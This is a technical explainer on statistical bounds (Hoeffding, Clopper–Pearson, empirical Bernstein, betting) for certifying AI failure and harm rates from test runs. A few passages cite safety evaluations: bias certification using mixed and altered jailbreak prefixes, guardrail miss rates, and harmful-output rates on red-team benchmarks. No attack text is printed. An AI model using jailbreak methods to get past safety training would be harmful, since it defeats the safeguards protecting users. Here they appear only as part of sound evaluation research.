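A larger test doesn't bring coverage closer to 95%, because the radius and the standard deviation of the average shrink at the same rate. In large samples, an evaluator who wanted 95% coverage in the worst case could set δ to 0.26. With 1,000 runs, the radius would be 2.6 points, and the limit would be too low about 5% of the time for a model with a 50% failure rate and less often for any other. But Hoeffding's theorem would guarantee only 74% coverage. Mathematicians have tried to close this gap by proving tighter bounds.

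### The missing factor

Hoeffding's argument bounds the tail probability at u standard deviations by e^(−u²/2) at best. The normal tail is smaller, roughly e^(−u²/2)/(u√(2π)) when u is large, so the ratio of the bound to the normal tail grows with u. At u = 2.45, the bound is 5% and the normal tail is 0.72%, about one-seventh as large.

Talagrand (1995), in *The missing factor in Hoeffding's inequalities*, put this factor back. Pelekis, Ramon and Wang (2015), in *On the Bernstein-Hoeffding method*, state the theorem in full. It starts from Hoeffding's sharper bound, the one with relative entropy, and multiplies it by

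θ(u) + K/√(nR(1 − R)).

The function θ behaves like the lost factor. At u = 2.45 it lies between 0.142 and 0.144, and 0.144 × 5% is 0.72%, which is the normal value. (The theorem is about sums that are too high. A certificate needs to rule out failure counts that are too low, so one counts successes instead, which leaves R(1 − R) unchanged.)

Talagrand proved that some constant K works for every n and R but didn't compute it, so an evaluator can't use the theorem to calculate a certificate. Even a small K would matter when failures are rare. For 1,000 runs and K = 1, the extra term would be 0.06 at a failure rate of 50% but 0.23 at 2%, which is more than θ itself. The theorem also applies only to deviations between K and nR(1 − R)/K failures. At 2%, that upper limit would be 19.6 failures even with K = 1, while the Hoeffding radius corresponds to 38.7. Bentkus observes about a companion result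 that the improvement fades when the variance is of order 1/n, as it is when a test is expected to produce about one failure.

Pelekis and colleagues derived a version without unknown constants, but it applies only to large deviations. For 1,000 runs and a failure rate of 50%, the average has to be off by at least 23 percentage points for the theorem to apply, but the errors relevant to a certificate are 3 or 4 points.

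Bentkus's own result is more useful here because everything in it can be computed. For independent scores between 0 and 1, and any whole number x, the probability that they add up to x or more is at most e (2.718) times the probability that a binomial variable with the same n and mean reaches x. For a model that fails half the time, the radius must bring the binomial tail down to 0.05/e, or 1.8%, which takes 2.09 standard deviations in large samples. The tail factor drops from Hoeffding's 1.49 to 1.27, and the number of runs drops from 2.2 to 1.6 times the figure from the normal approximation. The bound also adapts to R(1 − R) because the binomial variable has the model's failure rate, although R is unknown and the evaluator has to solve for it.

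If the scores are only 0 or 1 and come from independent draws, the number of failures is binomial and the factor e is unnecessary. Bentkus's theorem is useful for fractional scores, and it also covers some dependent sequences. For those sequences, Bentkus shows that the factor can't be lower than 2. Austern and Mackey found the same limitation in a later bound by Bentkus and coauthors, which for large n approaches at least twice the normal tail. This makes the tail factor at least 1.19 at δ = 0.05.

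Austern and Mackey's bound removes the tail factor completely in the limit, because it consists of the normal tail plus corrections that vanish as n grows. The corrections are large when n is small. For a failure rate of 50% and 1,000 runs, the simplest version of their formula guarantees only that the probability of an error larger than Hoeffding's radius is at most 15%, compared with 5% from Hoeffding's bound. It becomes tighter than Hoeffding's bound only from about 9,500 runs, though their full theorem is considerably tighter than this simple version. In *Gaussian-efficient testing by betting on the mean of bounded data*, Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas (2026) constructed an interval that is valid at every sample size and whose width approaches that of the normal interval, with the variance learned from the scores.

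For a reliable model, then, the variance factor loosens the bound more than the tail factor does. Removing the variance factor would save the coding agent's testers more than nine tenths of their runs at a 2% failure rate, while removing the tail factor would save about half.

### Fractional scores and narrower ranges

The variance factor in the table is a best case for scores that can be fractions. If r lies between 0 and 1, then r² ≤ r, so the variance is at most R(1 − R), with equality only if every score is 0 or 1. *Tighter Confidence Intervals for Rating Systems* (Nowak and Tánczos, 2019) uses this inequality to classify the standard bounds. Some replace the variance with R(1 − R), and Hoeffding's further replaces R(1 − R) with its maximum, 1/4.

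Suppose the coding agent's score is the share of unit tests it fails, and this share is spread evenly between 0 and 0.2. The mean is 0.1, the same as for an agent that fails one task in ten outright, but the standard deviation is 0.058 instead of 0.3. Hoeffding's radius is then 13 times the normal one, compared with 2.5 times for the agent that fails tasks outright.

The effect is also substantial in real scores. Nowak and Tánczos give the example of a caption in a cartoon contest that had 1,061 ratings between 1 and 5 stars. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the ratings have a mean of 0.28 and a variance of 0.068. A pass-or-fail score with the same mean would have a variance of 0.203, about three times as much. In their simulations with this distribution, a bound that relies on R(1 − R) needed almost three times as many ratings as their own method when samples were large, as expected from the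 ratio of the variances.

André and colleagues measured how loose the bound is in medical image segmentation, where a model outlines an organ or a tumor and is scored from 0 to 1 on how well the outline overlaps with the reference. They compared Hoeffding's interval with the usual t-distribution interval for 19 models on 12 tasks. Hoeffding's was typically more than 3 times as wide. It was still twice as wide for models whose scores varied more than most, and 7 times as wide where the scores varied little. The tail factor for a two-sided interval is 1.39, so ratios of 3, 2 and 7 correspond to standard deviations of roughly 0.23, 0.35 and 0.10.

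Hoeffding's bound also does not tighten when evaluators make scores less variable. Miller recommends asking a model each question several times and averaging the answers. In Miller's worked example, where the probability of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, two answers per question cut the variance by a third and six cut it by five ninths. Repetition can cut it by at most two thirds, because the differences between questions remain. With 1,000 questions, collecting six answers to each instead of one would reduce the normal radius from 2.6 points to 1.7. The Hoeffding radius for performance on new questions would stay at 3.9, because there are still only 1,000 independent scores and each average still lies between 0 and 1.

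The radius is proportional to the range of possible scores, so a narrower range shortens it. If a grading rubric can deduct at most 0.4, the radius for 1,000 runs falls from 3.9 points to 1.5. The limit on the range has to come from the rubric, not from the scores observed so far. Knowing that the model rarely fails doesn't shorten the radius, because a pass-or-fail score has a range of 1 even when R is tiny.

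Weighting the samples can also widen the range. *PAC Reasoning* (2025) uses Hoeffding's inequality to bound the accuracy a model loses when it answers without its long reasoning. The method checks only some of the examples, each with its own probability, and gives more weight to those that were less likely to be picked. The range in its Hoeffding bound is therefore the largest possible loss divided by the smallest of these probabilities. If that probability is 0.1, the radius is ten times as wide, and offsetting this takes a hundred times as many samples.

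### Reasons to accept the slack

The strongest argument for Hoeffding's radius is that it doesn't need a variance estimate. The observed variance is least reliable when failures are rare, which is also when using it appears to tighten the bound most. The batches that make the normal limit misleading are those with no failures. Valid methods can account for the uncertainty in the variance estimate, but doing so loosens the limit. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) shows that at moderate n, a limit based on the observed variance can be looser than Hoeffding's even though the variance is below 1/4.

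The Hoeffding radius is known before the first run, so a company can write into a contract that 3,745 runs give a margin of 2 points, whatever the results. A reader can check the certificate using only R̂, n and δ. The width of a variance-based limit depends on the results, and a reader needs the individual scores, or at least their spread, to reproduce it.

The extra coverage has limited value. A certificate that is too low in 0.7% of batches is safer than one that is too low in 5%, but an evaluator who wants 99.3% coverage can choose that level directly and use a tighter bound. For a reliable model, the radius would still be much smaller than Hoeffding's.

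How loose the bound is depends mostly on the level of risk. Mohandas, who calls Hoeffding's bounds "conservative but robust", uses a risk budget of 40%. At that level σ is 0.49, so ignoring the variance widens the radius by only 2%, and nearly all of the slack comes from the tail factor. For an agent that is supposed to fail in fewer than 1% of runs, ignoring the variance multiplies the radius by five, before counting the tail factor.

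## Tighter bounds for pass-or-fail outcomes

For pass-or-fail scores, the failure rate determines the variance. Hoeffding's certificate doesn't use this fact, but other bounds do, and they need no extra data. For the coding agent with 20 failures in 1,000 runs, they lower the certificate from 5.9% to about 3%.

### The bound that Hoeffding simplified

The sharper form in the 1963 paper comes from leaving out one step of the proof. The straight-line argument shows that, among all scores between 0 and 1 with mean R, a pass-or-fail score makes the expected exponential largest. Hoeffding's lemma then replaces that largest value with e^(s²/8), which no longer depends on R. If we keep the original value and choose the best s for it, the result for any a below R is

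Pr(R̂ ≤ a) ≤ e^(−n × kl(a, R)),

where

kl(a, p) = a ln(a/p) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − p)),

and 0 × ln 0 counts as 0. The quantity kl is the relative entropy, or Kullback–Leibler divergence, between two biased coins. It is zero when p = a and grows as p moves away from a. Seldin shows what it measures: if a model's failure rate is p, the probability that exactly a share a of n runs fail is at most e^(−n × kl(a, p)) and at least that value divided by n + 1. Many textbooks call the result the Chernoff bound.

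The certificate is the largest p, at or above R̂, for which

n × kl(R̂, p) ≤ ln(1/δ).

No formula gives this p directly, but kl rises steadily as p increases from R̂, so a computer can find p by repeatedly halving the search range. For 20 failures in 1,000 runs, the left side is 1.94 at p = 3% and 3.92 at p = 3.5%. The certificate is p = 3.28%, where the left side reaches ln 20, or 2.996.

Pinsker's inequality guarantees that this certificate is never wider than Hoeffding's. It states that

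kl(a, p) ≥ 2(p − a)².

To prove it, hold a fixed and let p increase from a. The slope of kl is (p − a)/(p(1 − p)). Since p(1 − p) is at most 1/4, the slope is at least 4(p − a), and summing it from a to p shows that kl is at least 2(p − a)². Any p that passes the relative-entropy test therefore satisfies 2n(p − R̂)² ≤ ln(1/δ), so it lies within the Hoeffding radius of R̂. The inequality is nearly tight near p = 1/2, but it is much looser at p = 3%, where p(1 − p) is 0.029 rather than 1/4.

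A refined version of Pinsker's inequality leads to a formula that needs only a calculator:

R ≤ R̂ + √(2R̂ ln(1/δ)/n) + 2 ln(1/δ)/n.

This bound gives 3.7% for the coding agent. When R̂ is close to 0, the last term dominates, so the radius shrinks like 1/n instead of 1/√n.

Some versions of the relative-entropy bound have ln(2√n/δ) in place of ln(1/δ). Seldin needs the larger term for PAC-Bayesian analysis, which bounds the risk of randomized mixtures of models. An evaluator certifying one fixed model can use ln(1/δ), which gives a tighter bound. With no failures in 1,000 runs, the larger term raises the certificate from 0.30% to 0.71%.

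### Inverting the binomial distribution

If the scores are 0 or 1 and the draws are independent and identically distributed, the number of failures has a binomial distribution, and an evaluator can compute an upper bound on the failure rate directly from the tail of that distribution. Clopper and Pearson published this method in 1934. After observing k failures in n draws, the evaluator finds the failure rate p at which k or fewer failures would occur with probability exactly δ. The evaluator rules out any higher rate because it would produce k or fewer failures with probability less than δ.

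Statistical software computes this limit as the 1 − δ quantile of a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k. For 20 failures in 1,000 runs, the limit is 2.89%. Its radius is 0.89 points, compared with 1.28 for the relative entropy bound, although Seldin calls the gain over relative entropy minor. Reaching a radius of 0.89 points would take about twice as many runs with the relative entropy bound and nearly 19,000 runs with Hoeffding's bound.

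| Failures in 1,000 runs | Hoeffding | Relative entropy | Clopper–Pearson |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3.9% | 0.30% | 0.30% |
| 5 | 4.4% | 1.26% | 1.05% |
| 20 | 5.9% | 3.28% | 2.89% |
| 100 | 13.9% | 12.5% | 11.7% |
| 500 | 53.9% | 53.9% | 52.6% |

Statisticians call the Clopper–Pearson limit exact because it uses the binomial distribution without approximation. Its coverage is still usually above 1 − δ, because failures come in whole numbers. At a true risk of 2%, the limit is too low only if a batch of 1,000 has 12 failures or fewer. That happens in about 3.8% of batches, so coverage is about 96.2%. At the same risk, coverage is about 99.0% for the relative-entropy limit and about 100% for Hoeffding's.

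### When no run fails

With no failures, the two tighter limits coincide. The probability of n successes in a row is (1 − p)^n, and setting it equal to δ gives

p = 1 − δ^(1/n).

The relative-entropy condition reduces to the same equation because kl(0, p) = −ln(1 − p). For 1,000 runs at δ = 0.05, both limits are 0.30%, while Hoeffding's is 3.9%. The rule of three, a common shortcut, approximates the 95% limit by 3/n.

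Hoeffding's bound requires 14,979 runs without a failure to certify a risk below 1%, while the exact limit requires 299. For a risk below 0.1%, they require 1,497,867 and 2,995 runs. A target ten times stricter requires about a hundred times as many runs with Hoeffding's bound and about ten times as many with the exact limit.

A test that tolerates no failures needs few runs, but a good model can easily fail it. A model with a true risk of 0.1% gets through 299 runs without a failure only 74% of the time. If the testers plan 473 runs and allow one failure, the exact limit stays below 1%, and the same model passes 92% of the time. They have to choose the plan in advance. If they ran 299 tasks and extended the test to 473 whenever they saw exactly one failure, a model with a true risk of 1% would pass 7.6% of the time, not 5%.

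Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the zero-failure limit to public safety benchmarks. If a model produced no harmful outputs on the 520 prompts of AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, the exact limit would be 0.57%, compared with 5.4% from Hoeffding's bound. For a 2,100-question test with no failures, the exact limit is 0.14%. Kaur concludes that such benchmarks are large enough for harms that occur about once in a hundred prompts but far too small for much rarer ones. A model with a true rate of 1 in 10,000 has a 95% chance of producing nothing harmful on all 520 prompts, so a clean result is hardly evidence against a rate that low.

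Kaur also gives a case in which the result of the exact method depends on what counts as a trial. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported that 4 of 328 held-out prompts led to a response more harmful than a fixed refusal. The two-sided 95% interval for the share of such prompts is 0.33% to 3.09%. But the evaluators sampled five responses per prompt, and the card doesn't say how many of the 1,640 responses were more harmful than the refusal. The interval therefore bounds the rate per prompt, although users receive individual responses. Treating the result as 4 failures in 1,640 trials would give a much lower limit, but this would be unjustified because the 4 is a count of prompts.

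### Binomial certificates for language models

*Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* (Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduces LLMCert-B, a certification method based on Clopper–Pearson intervals. Each trial starts with a set of prompts that differ only in a demographic term, such as "man" or "woman". The method puts the same random prefix before every prompt, and an automatic detector compares the model's responses. The trial counts as unbiased if the detector finds no disparity. Fifty trials give a two-sided 95% interval for the probability of an unbiased result.

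With only 50 trials, the choice of bound matters a lot. If all 50 are unbiased, the exact interval allows a bias rate of up to 7.1%, and the two-sided Hoeffding interval up to 19.2%. Even with the exact interval, the lower limit on a model's unbiased rate can't exceed 92.9% with so few trials. Several models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reached or nearly reached that maximum, so their certificates don't show which is least biased.

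The certificates did separate weaker models from stronger ones. When the prefixes mixed and altered known jailbreaks (prompts written to defeat safety training), the average interval for the rate of unbiased responses to prompts about professions was 22% to 42% for Mistral-7B and 80% to 96% for GPT-4. GPT-4 was unbiased 99.9% of the time with the main jailbreak in its original form, so testing only that prompt would have missed the bias that appeared with the mixed and altered versions. The certificates apply to the detector's verdicts, which matched human perception of bias in 76% of cases on these prompts.

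*Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) applies the one-sided limit to guardrails, which are language models that detect attacks in incoming requests. Here n counts only the attacks in the certification data, and k is the number the guardrail misses. If a certification set of 1,000 requests contains 50 attacks, the upper limit on the miss rate is therefore 5.8% even if the guardrail catches every attack.

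The same calculation works for a single prompt, with the randomness coming from the model's choice of words. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) computes 99% Clopper–Pearson intervals for the probability that a model answers one fixed prompt harmfully. The model gave no harmful answers at a sampling temperature of 0.7, so the lower limit was zero. At a temperature of 1.0 it gave four, and the limits jumped each time one appeared. The paper's two-sided formula for zero failures uses δ/2 in place of δ. A reader who needs only an upper limit can use the full δ, which lowers the limit by about 19% at δ = 0.05.

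Even the exact limit is loose when harmful outputs are very rare. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports queries for which harmful outputs appeared only after 10,000 or more samples. If none of 10,000 samples is harmful, the limit is 0.03%, which allows an expected 300,000 harmful answers in a billion. No valid method based only on counting failures in independent runs can do much better, because a model with a risk just under 0.03% would produce 10,000 harmless samples slightly more than 5% of the time.

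Both papers therefore use other kinds of evidence. *Estimating Tail Risks* steers the model towards harmful outputs and uses rare-event statistics to estimate how often they would occur without steering. Nazeri and colleagues search the tree of possible answers and add up the probabilities the model assigns to the harmful ones they find. The total is a guaranteed lower bound on the true probability of an answer that the classifier labels harmful. It can show that a model's risk is above some threshold, but can't certify that the risk is below it.

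### Normal intervals in small evaluations

Many evaluators rely on the central limit theorem (CLT) instead of Hoeffding's bound or the binomial distribution, and report the average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested how well this interval works with fewer than a few hundred questions. Benchmarks this small are common because expert-written questions are expensive. The mathematics contest AIME has 15 problems, and MLE Bench, a test of machine-learning engineering, has 75 tasks.

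The simulation drew 100 true accuracies uniformly between 0 and 1 and generated 200 tests for each, at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. Because the true accuracies were known, it could measure how often each type of interval contained them. At 100 questions, nominal 95% normal intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time, and the shortfall was larger in smaller tests. Bootstrap intervals, which are computed by resampling the observed scores, also contained it less than 95% of the time.

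The normal limit falls below the true risk too often, mainly because a batch with unusually few failures lowers the average, which also shrinks the estimated standard error. Suppose a model has a true risk of 10% and is run 100 times. If 6 runs fail, the one-sided 95% normal limit is 9.9%, just too low, while the exact limit is 11.5%. Six or fewer failures occur in 11.7% of batches, so the normal limit has 88.3% coverage. Using real results from a 20-question tool-use benchmark, Bowyer and colleagues found that some normal intervals had zero width and others extended beyond 100%.

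They recommend the Wilson interval, which uses the variance at each candidate p instead of the variance at R̂, or a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior. They advise against Clopper–Pearson as "overly conservative". They scored the methods on whether the error bars are right on average over many models, so that advice is less suited to a certificate, which has to hold for the particular model under test. With no failures in 1,000 runs, for example, the one-sided 95% Wilson limit is 0.27%. A model with a true risk of 0.28% has no failures in 6.1% of such batches, and the limit is then below the true risk, so the coverage is 93.9% instead of 95%.

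The choice between the Bayesian and exact methods hardly matters for upper limits on rare failures. With a uniform prior, the Bayesian upper limit equals the Clopper–Pearson limit for the same number of failures and one more successful run. For the coding agent, the Bayesian and Clopper–Pearson limits from the same runs differ by about 0.003 percentage points.

### Scores with partial credit

The Clopper–Pearson guarantee holds only for scores of 0 or 1, because a sum of fractional scores does not have a binomial distribution. For example, two runs that always score 0.5 have a total of 1 every time, whereas two pass-or-fail runs with the same mean have a total of 1 or less only 75% of the time. The binomial tail can therefore understate the probability of a low total. Evaluators have two valid ways to convert fractional scores. They can count every score above 0 as a failure, but this may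 raise the risk considerably. They can also randomly round each score r to 1 with probability r and to 0 otherwise, which preserves R, but two evaluators with the same data may then report different certificates.

The relative-entropy bound also holds for fractional scores, with no change to its proof. Nowak and Tánczos compare it with Hoeffding's bound using the Amazon ratings of a shoe. Hoeffding's bound gives a 90% interval of 4.10–4.40 stars for the mean rating, and the relative-entropy bound gives 4.13–4.36. The gain is modest because the mean is well inside the 1-to-5 scale.

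Bentkus's inequality includes a factor of e on the binomial tail. To use it, the evaluator rounds the total score up to a whole number and computes a Clopper–Pearson limit with δ/e in place of δ. For a total score of 20 over 1,000 runs, this gives 3.15%, compared with 3.28% from the relative-entropy bound. For a total of 0, it gives 0.40%, compared with 0.30%.

The Hoeffding–Bentkus bound is the smaller of the two limits. Each limit can use the full δ, although choosing the better of two certificates after seeing the data would normally require splitting δ between them. For any given true risk, each limit is too low exactly when R̂ falls below some threshold. The smaller limit is too low when R̂ falls below the higher threshold, and the inequality that gives that threshold guarantees that this happens with probability at most δ.

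*C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) applies this bound to a system that checks a model's answer claim by claim as the model writes it, and rewrites claims that a guardrail model flags. The failure score is the guardrail's estimated probability that the answer is unsafe, so it can be any value from 0 to 1. In tests with adversarial prompts on two Llama models, the certified limits were above the average risk on held-out prompts, and the claim-by-claim method had the lowest certified risk of the methods compared.

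Kang and colleagues state their theorem as a limit on the risk for an input x, but the two inequalities only support a limit on the expected score over the distribution the calibration prompts came from. They acknowledge that the certificate also depends heavily on the guardrail's quality.

Both halves of the Hoeffding–Bentkus bound compare the scores with pass-or-fail scores of the same mean, which vary as much as scores with that mean can. In Seldin's extreme example, every run scores exactly 0.5, so the average never varies, yet the relative-entropy radius is about the same as Hoeffding's.

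Seldin describes a remedy by Wu and colleagues for rubrics with only a few possible scores. Their split-kl bound breaks each score into pass-or-fail questions. Say a minor fault scores 0.2 and a full failure scores 1, and 1,000 runs produce 100 minor faults and no full failures. The risk is 0.2 times the probability of scoring at least 0.2, plus 0.8 times the probability of scoring 1. If each probability gets half of δ, the relative-entropy limits are 12.8% and 0.37%, and the certificate is 2.85%. Exact limits are also valid because both questions are pass-or-fail, and they lower the certificate to 2.7%.

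Splitting loosens the bound when there are many possible scores, because each score gets only a share of δ. Bounds that estimate the variance avoid this problem. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* studied 716 configurations and found that these bounds certified more of them at strict risk targets than Hoeffding's bound did.

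## Bounds that learn the variance from the data

The exact and relative-entropy limits suit pass-or-fail scores because the failure rate determines the variance of such scores. When tasks give partial credit, scores with the same mean can have different variances. An agent that fails between 0% and 20% of the unit tests on every task, and 10% on average, gets the same relative-entropy certificate as one that fails 10% of its tasks outright, although the first agent's scores vary far less. A bound that uses the variance can give the first agent a lower certificate.

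### If the variance were known

Let σ² be the variance of a single score. Bennett's inequality, in the form Maurer and Pontil quote, gives with probability at least 1 − δ

R ≤ R̂ + √(2σ² ln(1/δ)/n) + ln(1/δ)/(3n).

For the coding agent with a true risk of 2%, 1,000 runs and δ = 0.05, the square-root term is 1.08 percentage points and the last term is 0.10 percentage points.

The proof differs from Hoeffding's only in the limit on each of the n factors. Seldin proves the closely related Bernstein inequality, which leads to the same formula, by bringing the variance into that limit. Write Z for R − r, which has mean zero and never exceeds 1, and expand the exponential:

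e^(sZ) = 1 + sZ + s²Z²/2 + s³Z³/6 + …

The term sZ averages to zero, and s²Z²/2 averages to s²σ²/2. Each later term equals the one before it multiplied by sZ and divided by 3, then 4, then 5, so for positive Z the terms shrink at least as fast as a geometric series with ratio s/3. (For negative Z, the first three terms alone are already an upper limit.) For s below 3, this gives

E[e^(sZ)] ≤ e^(s²σ²/(2(1 − s/3))).

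Without the s/3, this would be Hoeffding's lemma with σ² in place of 1/4, and the radius would be just the square root. The s/3 is needed because the variance may come from a few large deviations, and it produces the last term of the radius. That term shrinks like 1/n, so it matters only when n or σ² is small.

Testers could agree in advance on an upper limit for the unknown σ², but if the true variance is higher, the certificate is invalid.

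### What it costs to estimate the variance

Maurer and Pontil replace σ² with the sample variance V, which is half the average squared difference between two runs, taken over all pairs. With probability at least 1 − δ,

R ≤ R̂ + √(2V ln(2/δ)/n) + 7 ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1)).

This is an empirical Bernstein bound. The evaluator can compute the right-hand side from the sample without knowing anything else about the scores except their range.

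The proof needs a safe upper limit on σ. Maurer and Pontil show that the sample standard deviation itself is unlikely to be much too low: for any error allowance δ′, with probability at least 1 − δ′,

σ ≤ √V + √(2 ln(1/δ′)/(n − 1)).

The proof splits δ equally between the limit on σ and Bennett's inequality, so ln(1/δ) becomes ln(2/δ) in both. Substituting the limit on σ into Bennett's square root gives √(2V ln(2/δ)/n) plus a term that is at most 2 ln(2/δ)/(n − 1). Adding Bennett's last term, ln(2/δ)/(3n), gives the factor of 7/3. Six sevenths of the additive term therefore comes from having to estimate the variance.

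For 20 failures in 1,000 runs, V is 0.0196 and the radius is 2.06 points, made up as follows.

| Part of the radius | Percentage points |
| --- | --- |
| Bennett's square root, with V as the variance | 1.08 |
| Splitting δ between two statements | 0.12 |
| Allowance for a variance higher than V | 0.74 |
| Bennett's last term | 0.12 |

The certificate is 4.1%, compared with 5.9% from Hoeffding's bound.

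The allowance for a higher variance matters most when no run fails, which is also when the normal limit is unreliable. After 1,000 successes, V is 0, but Maurer and Pontil's limit on σ is 0.086, the standard deviation of a model that fails 0.74% of the time. Their certificate is 0.86%, which is valid but nearly three times the exact limit of 0.30%.

Audibert and colleagues had found an earlier bound of this kind while studying bandit problems, in which an algorithm has to learn which of several options gives the highest average reward. According to *PAC-Bayesian aggregation and multi-armed bandits* (2010), their bound has ln(3/δ) in both terms and a factor of 3 in the last one, where Bennett's inequality has 1/3. For the coding agent, the radius of their bound would be 2.5 points. Seldin mentions a later improvement by Gao and Zhou, who replaced n − 1 with n in the last term for samples of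 at least five. At 1,000 runs, this changes the radius by less than a thousandth of a point.

Leaving out the separate step for the variance gives a larger improvement. The "unexpected Bernstein" inequality, which Seldin also presents, uses the average of r² directly. The best value of s then depends on the data, so the evaluator fixes a short list of values before testing, picks the one that gives the lowest limit, and accounts for the choice with a union bound. With a list of four values, the coding agent's certificate falls to 3.6%. This works because r² is close to zero on most runs. If every run scored exactly 0.5, the average of r² would be 0.25 even though the variance would be zero, and with the same list the bound would be looser than Hoeffding's.

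Maurer and Pontil's bound doesn't require every run to have the same expected score, so it also holds for repeated runs on a fixed benchmark. But their V then includes the differences between easy and hard problems as well as the randomness of each run. In Ye's example, where the model always solves the same half of the problems, V is about 0.25.

### Where it overtakes Hoeffding's bound

An empirical Bernstein radius is smaller than Hoeffding's only when the reduction from low variance exceeds the additive term, which is large in small samples. At 50 runs and δ = 0.05, the additive term is 17.6 points and Hoeffding's entire radius is 17.3, so Hoeffding's bound is tighter even if every run has the same score. The table gives the number of runs at which empirical Bernstein becomes tighter than the one-sided Hoeffding bound.

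| Failure rate in the sample | Sample variance | Runs needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0 | 52 |
| 1% | 0.010 | 84 |
| 5% | 0.048 | about 190 |
| 14% | 0.12 | about 940 |
| 20% | 0.16 | about 3,900 |
| 29% or more | above 0.203 | never |

The last row follows from the split of δ. In very large samples the additive term becomes negligible, so we only need to compare √(2V ln(2/δ)) with √(ln(1/δ)/2). At δ = 0.05, the first is smaller only if V is below 0.203. For fractional scores only the variance column matters, and a model with an average score of 0.5 can easily have a variance of 0.01.

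*Near-Optimal Confidence Sequences for Bounded Random Variables* found the same pattern in confidence limits that stay valid as samples arrive. In simulations with a 10% failure rate, Bernstein-type intervals were wider than the Hoeffding version for small and moderate samples, so the Bernstein methods performed poorly when an algorithm used the intervals to find the best of several options. Another experiment estimated an average to within 10% of its value, using observations that were each the mean of m random numbers. Raising m from 1 to 1,000 cut the variance of the observations by a factor of 1,000. The Hoeffding version needed roughly the same number of observations throughout, while the methods that estimate the variance needed fewer as m increased. The paper's own method, which combines an estimated variance with one of Bentkus's tail bounds instead of an exponential one, needed 14%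 to 34% fewer observations than the next best method.

An evaluator has to choose between the Hoeffding and empirical Bernstein bounds before testing, or split δ between them. A small pilot on separate tasks can show whether the variance is low enough for empirical Bernstein to give the tighter bound.

To certify the best of k prompts, Maurer and Pontil replace ln(2/δ) in their bound with ln(2k/δ). With twenty prompts and 1,000 tasks, a prompt with 20 failures has a radius of 3.2 points, compared with 5.5 from Hoeffding's bound. They also propose choosing the prompt with the lowest sum of average loss and a multiple of √(V/n), rather than the one with the lowest average loss. If two prompts have the same average, this rule favors the one whose losses vary less. It cannot break such a tie for pass-or-fail scores, because equal averages mean equal variances.

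### Betting against a candidate risk

Estimating the variance before bounding the risk uses up part of δ. In *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2022) avoid this by betting against a candidate value m for the risk, run by run. If the bets make a lot of money, m is probably wrong.

For an upper limit on the risk, the game goes like this. The evaluator starts with a wealth of 1. Before each run, the evaluator picks a stake κ of at least 0, and after seeing the score r multiplies the wealth by

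1 + κ(m − r).

A score below m increases the wealth, and a score above m reduces it. To keep the wealth from going negative, κ must not exceed 1/(1 − m). If the true risk is m, then m − r averages to zero and the expected multiplier is 1, so the game is fair. If the true risk is lower than m, scores average less than m and the evaluator can make money.

With m = 4% and a stake of 0.5 on every run, a success multiplies the wealth by 1.02, and an outright failure multiplies it by 0.52. Five runs might go as follows.

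| Run | Score | Multiplier | Wealth afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 1.02 | 1.020 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.02 | 1.040 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.52 | 0.541 |
| 4 | 0 | 1.02 | 0.552 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.895 | 0.494 |

About 33 successes make up for one failure. A model that fails 4% of the time has only 24 successes per failure, so the evaluator usually loses money. The expected wealth still stays at 1 because a few lucky sequences produce very large gains. A model that fails 2% of the time has 49 successes per failure, and the wealth typically reaches 20 after about 470 runs.

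The number 20 is 1/δ for δ = 0.05. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the wealth in a fair game ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. To see why, suppose the evaluator stops playing as soon as the wealth reaches 20. Stopping leaves the expected wealth at 1. If more than 5% of games reached 20, those games alone would contribute more than 0.05 × 20 = 1 to the average, which is impossible. The evaluator can therefore exclude m once the wealth reaches 20, and the probability of excluding the true risk is at most 5%.

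The evaluator plays one such game for every m between 0 and 1, using the same scores. If the stake is the same in every game, wealth increases with m, so the excluded values are all those above some point, which is the certificate. With 20 failures in 1,000 runs and a stake of 0.5, the final wealth is 3.7 at m = 3%, 20 at m = 3.33% and about 560 at m = 4%, so the certificate is 3.33%. The evaluator needs no union bound over the games, because the certificate is too low only if the one game played at the true risk reaches 20.

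Hoeffding's bound is a special case of the same construction, but the expected value of its multiplier, e^(s(m − r) − s²/8), can be below 1. At a true risk of 50%, it is almost exactly 1. At 2%, with the best s for 1,000 runs, the evaluator loses an average of 0.28% of the wealth per run, so the expected wealth after 1,000 runs is 0.06 instead of 1. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas identify this as one source of looseness, and their multiplier removes it because its expected value is exactly 1 whatever the variance.

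They also used the sequential approach to improve the empirical Bernstein bound. Hoeffding's multiplier includes a penalty of s²/8 for every run. In theirs, the penalty is roughly s²/2 times the squared distance between the run's score and the average of the earlier scores. This equals Hoeffding's penalty when scores are always 0.5 away from that average, and it is smaller when scores are steadier. In large samples, the width of the resulting interval approaches what Bennett's inequality would give with the true variance. Maurer and Pontil's two-sided 95% interval stays 9% wider, no matter how many runs there are.

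### How much to stake

The stake determines how tight a betting bound is. With the highest possible stake, 1/(1 − m), an unbroken run of successes gives the exact zero-failure limit, so 59 successes are enough to exclude a risk of 5%. But a single failure then reduces the wealth to zero, and the evaluator can never exclude that m. With a stake of 0.5, excluding 5% takes 122 successes in a row, but a failure reduces the wealth without wiping it out.

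For pass-or-fail scores and a planned number of runs, the evaluator can choose a stake for each m in advance so that the certificate equals the relative-entropy limit. For 1,000 runs and m = 3.28%, that stake is 0.40, and the wealth for the coding agent is 20 when exactly 20 runs fail.

The next table compares the bounds for five sets of 1,000 scores at δ = 0.05. The betting bound uses a stake of 0.5 throughout.

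| Scores | Hoeffding | Relative entropy | Empirical Bernstein | Betting |
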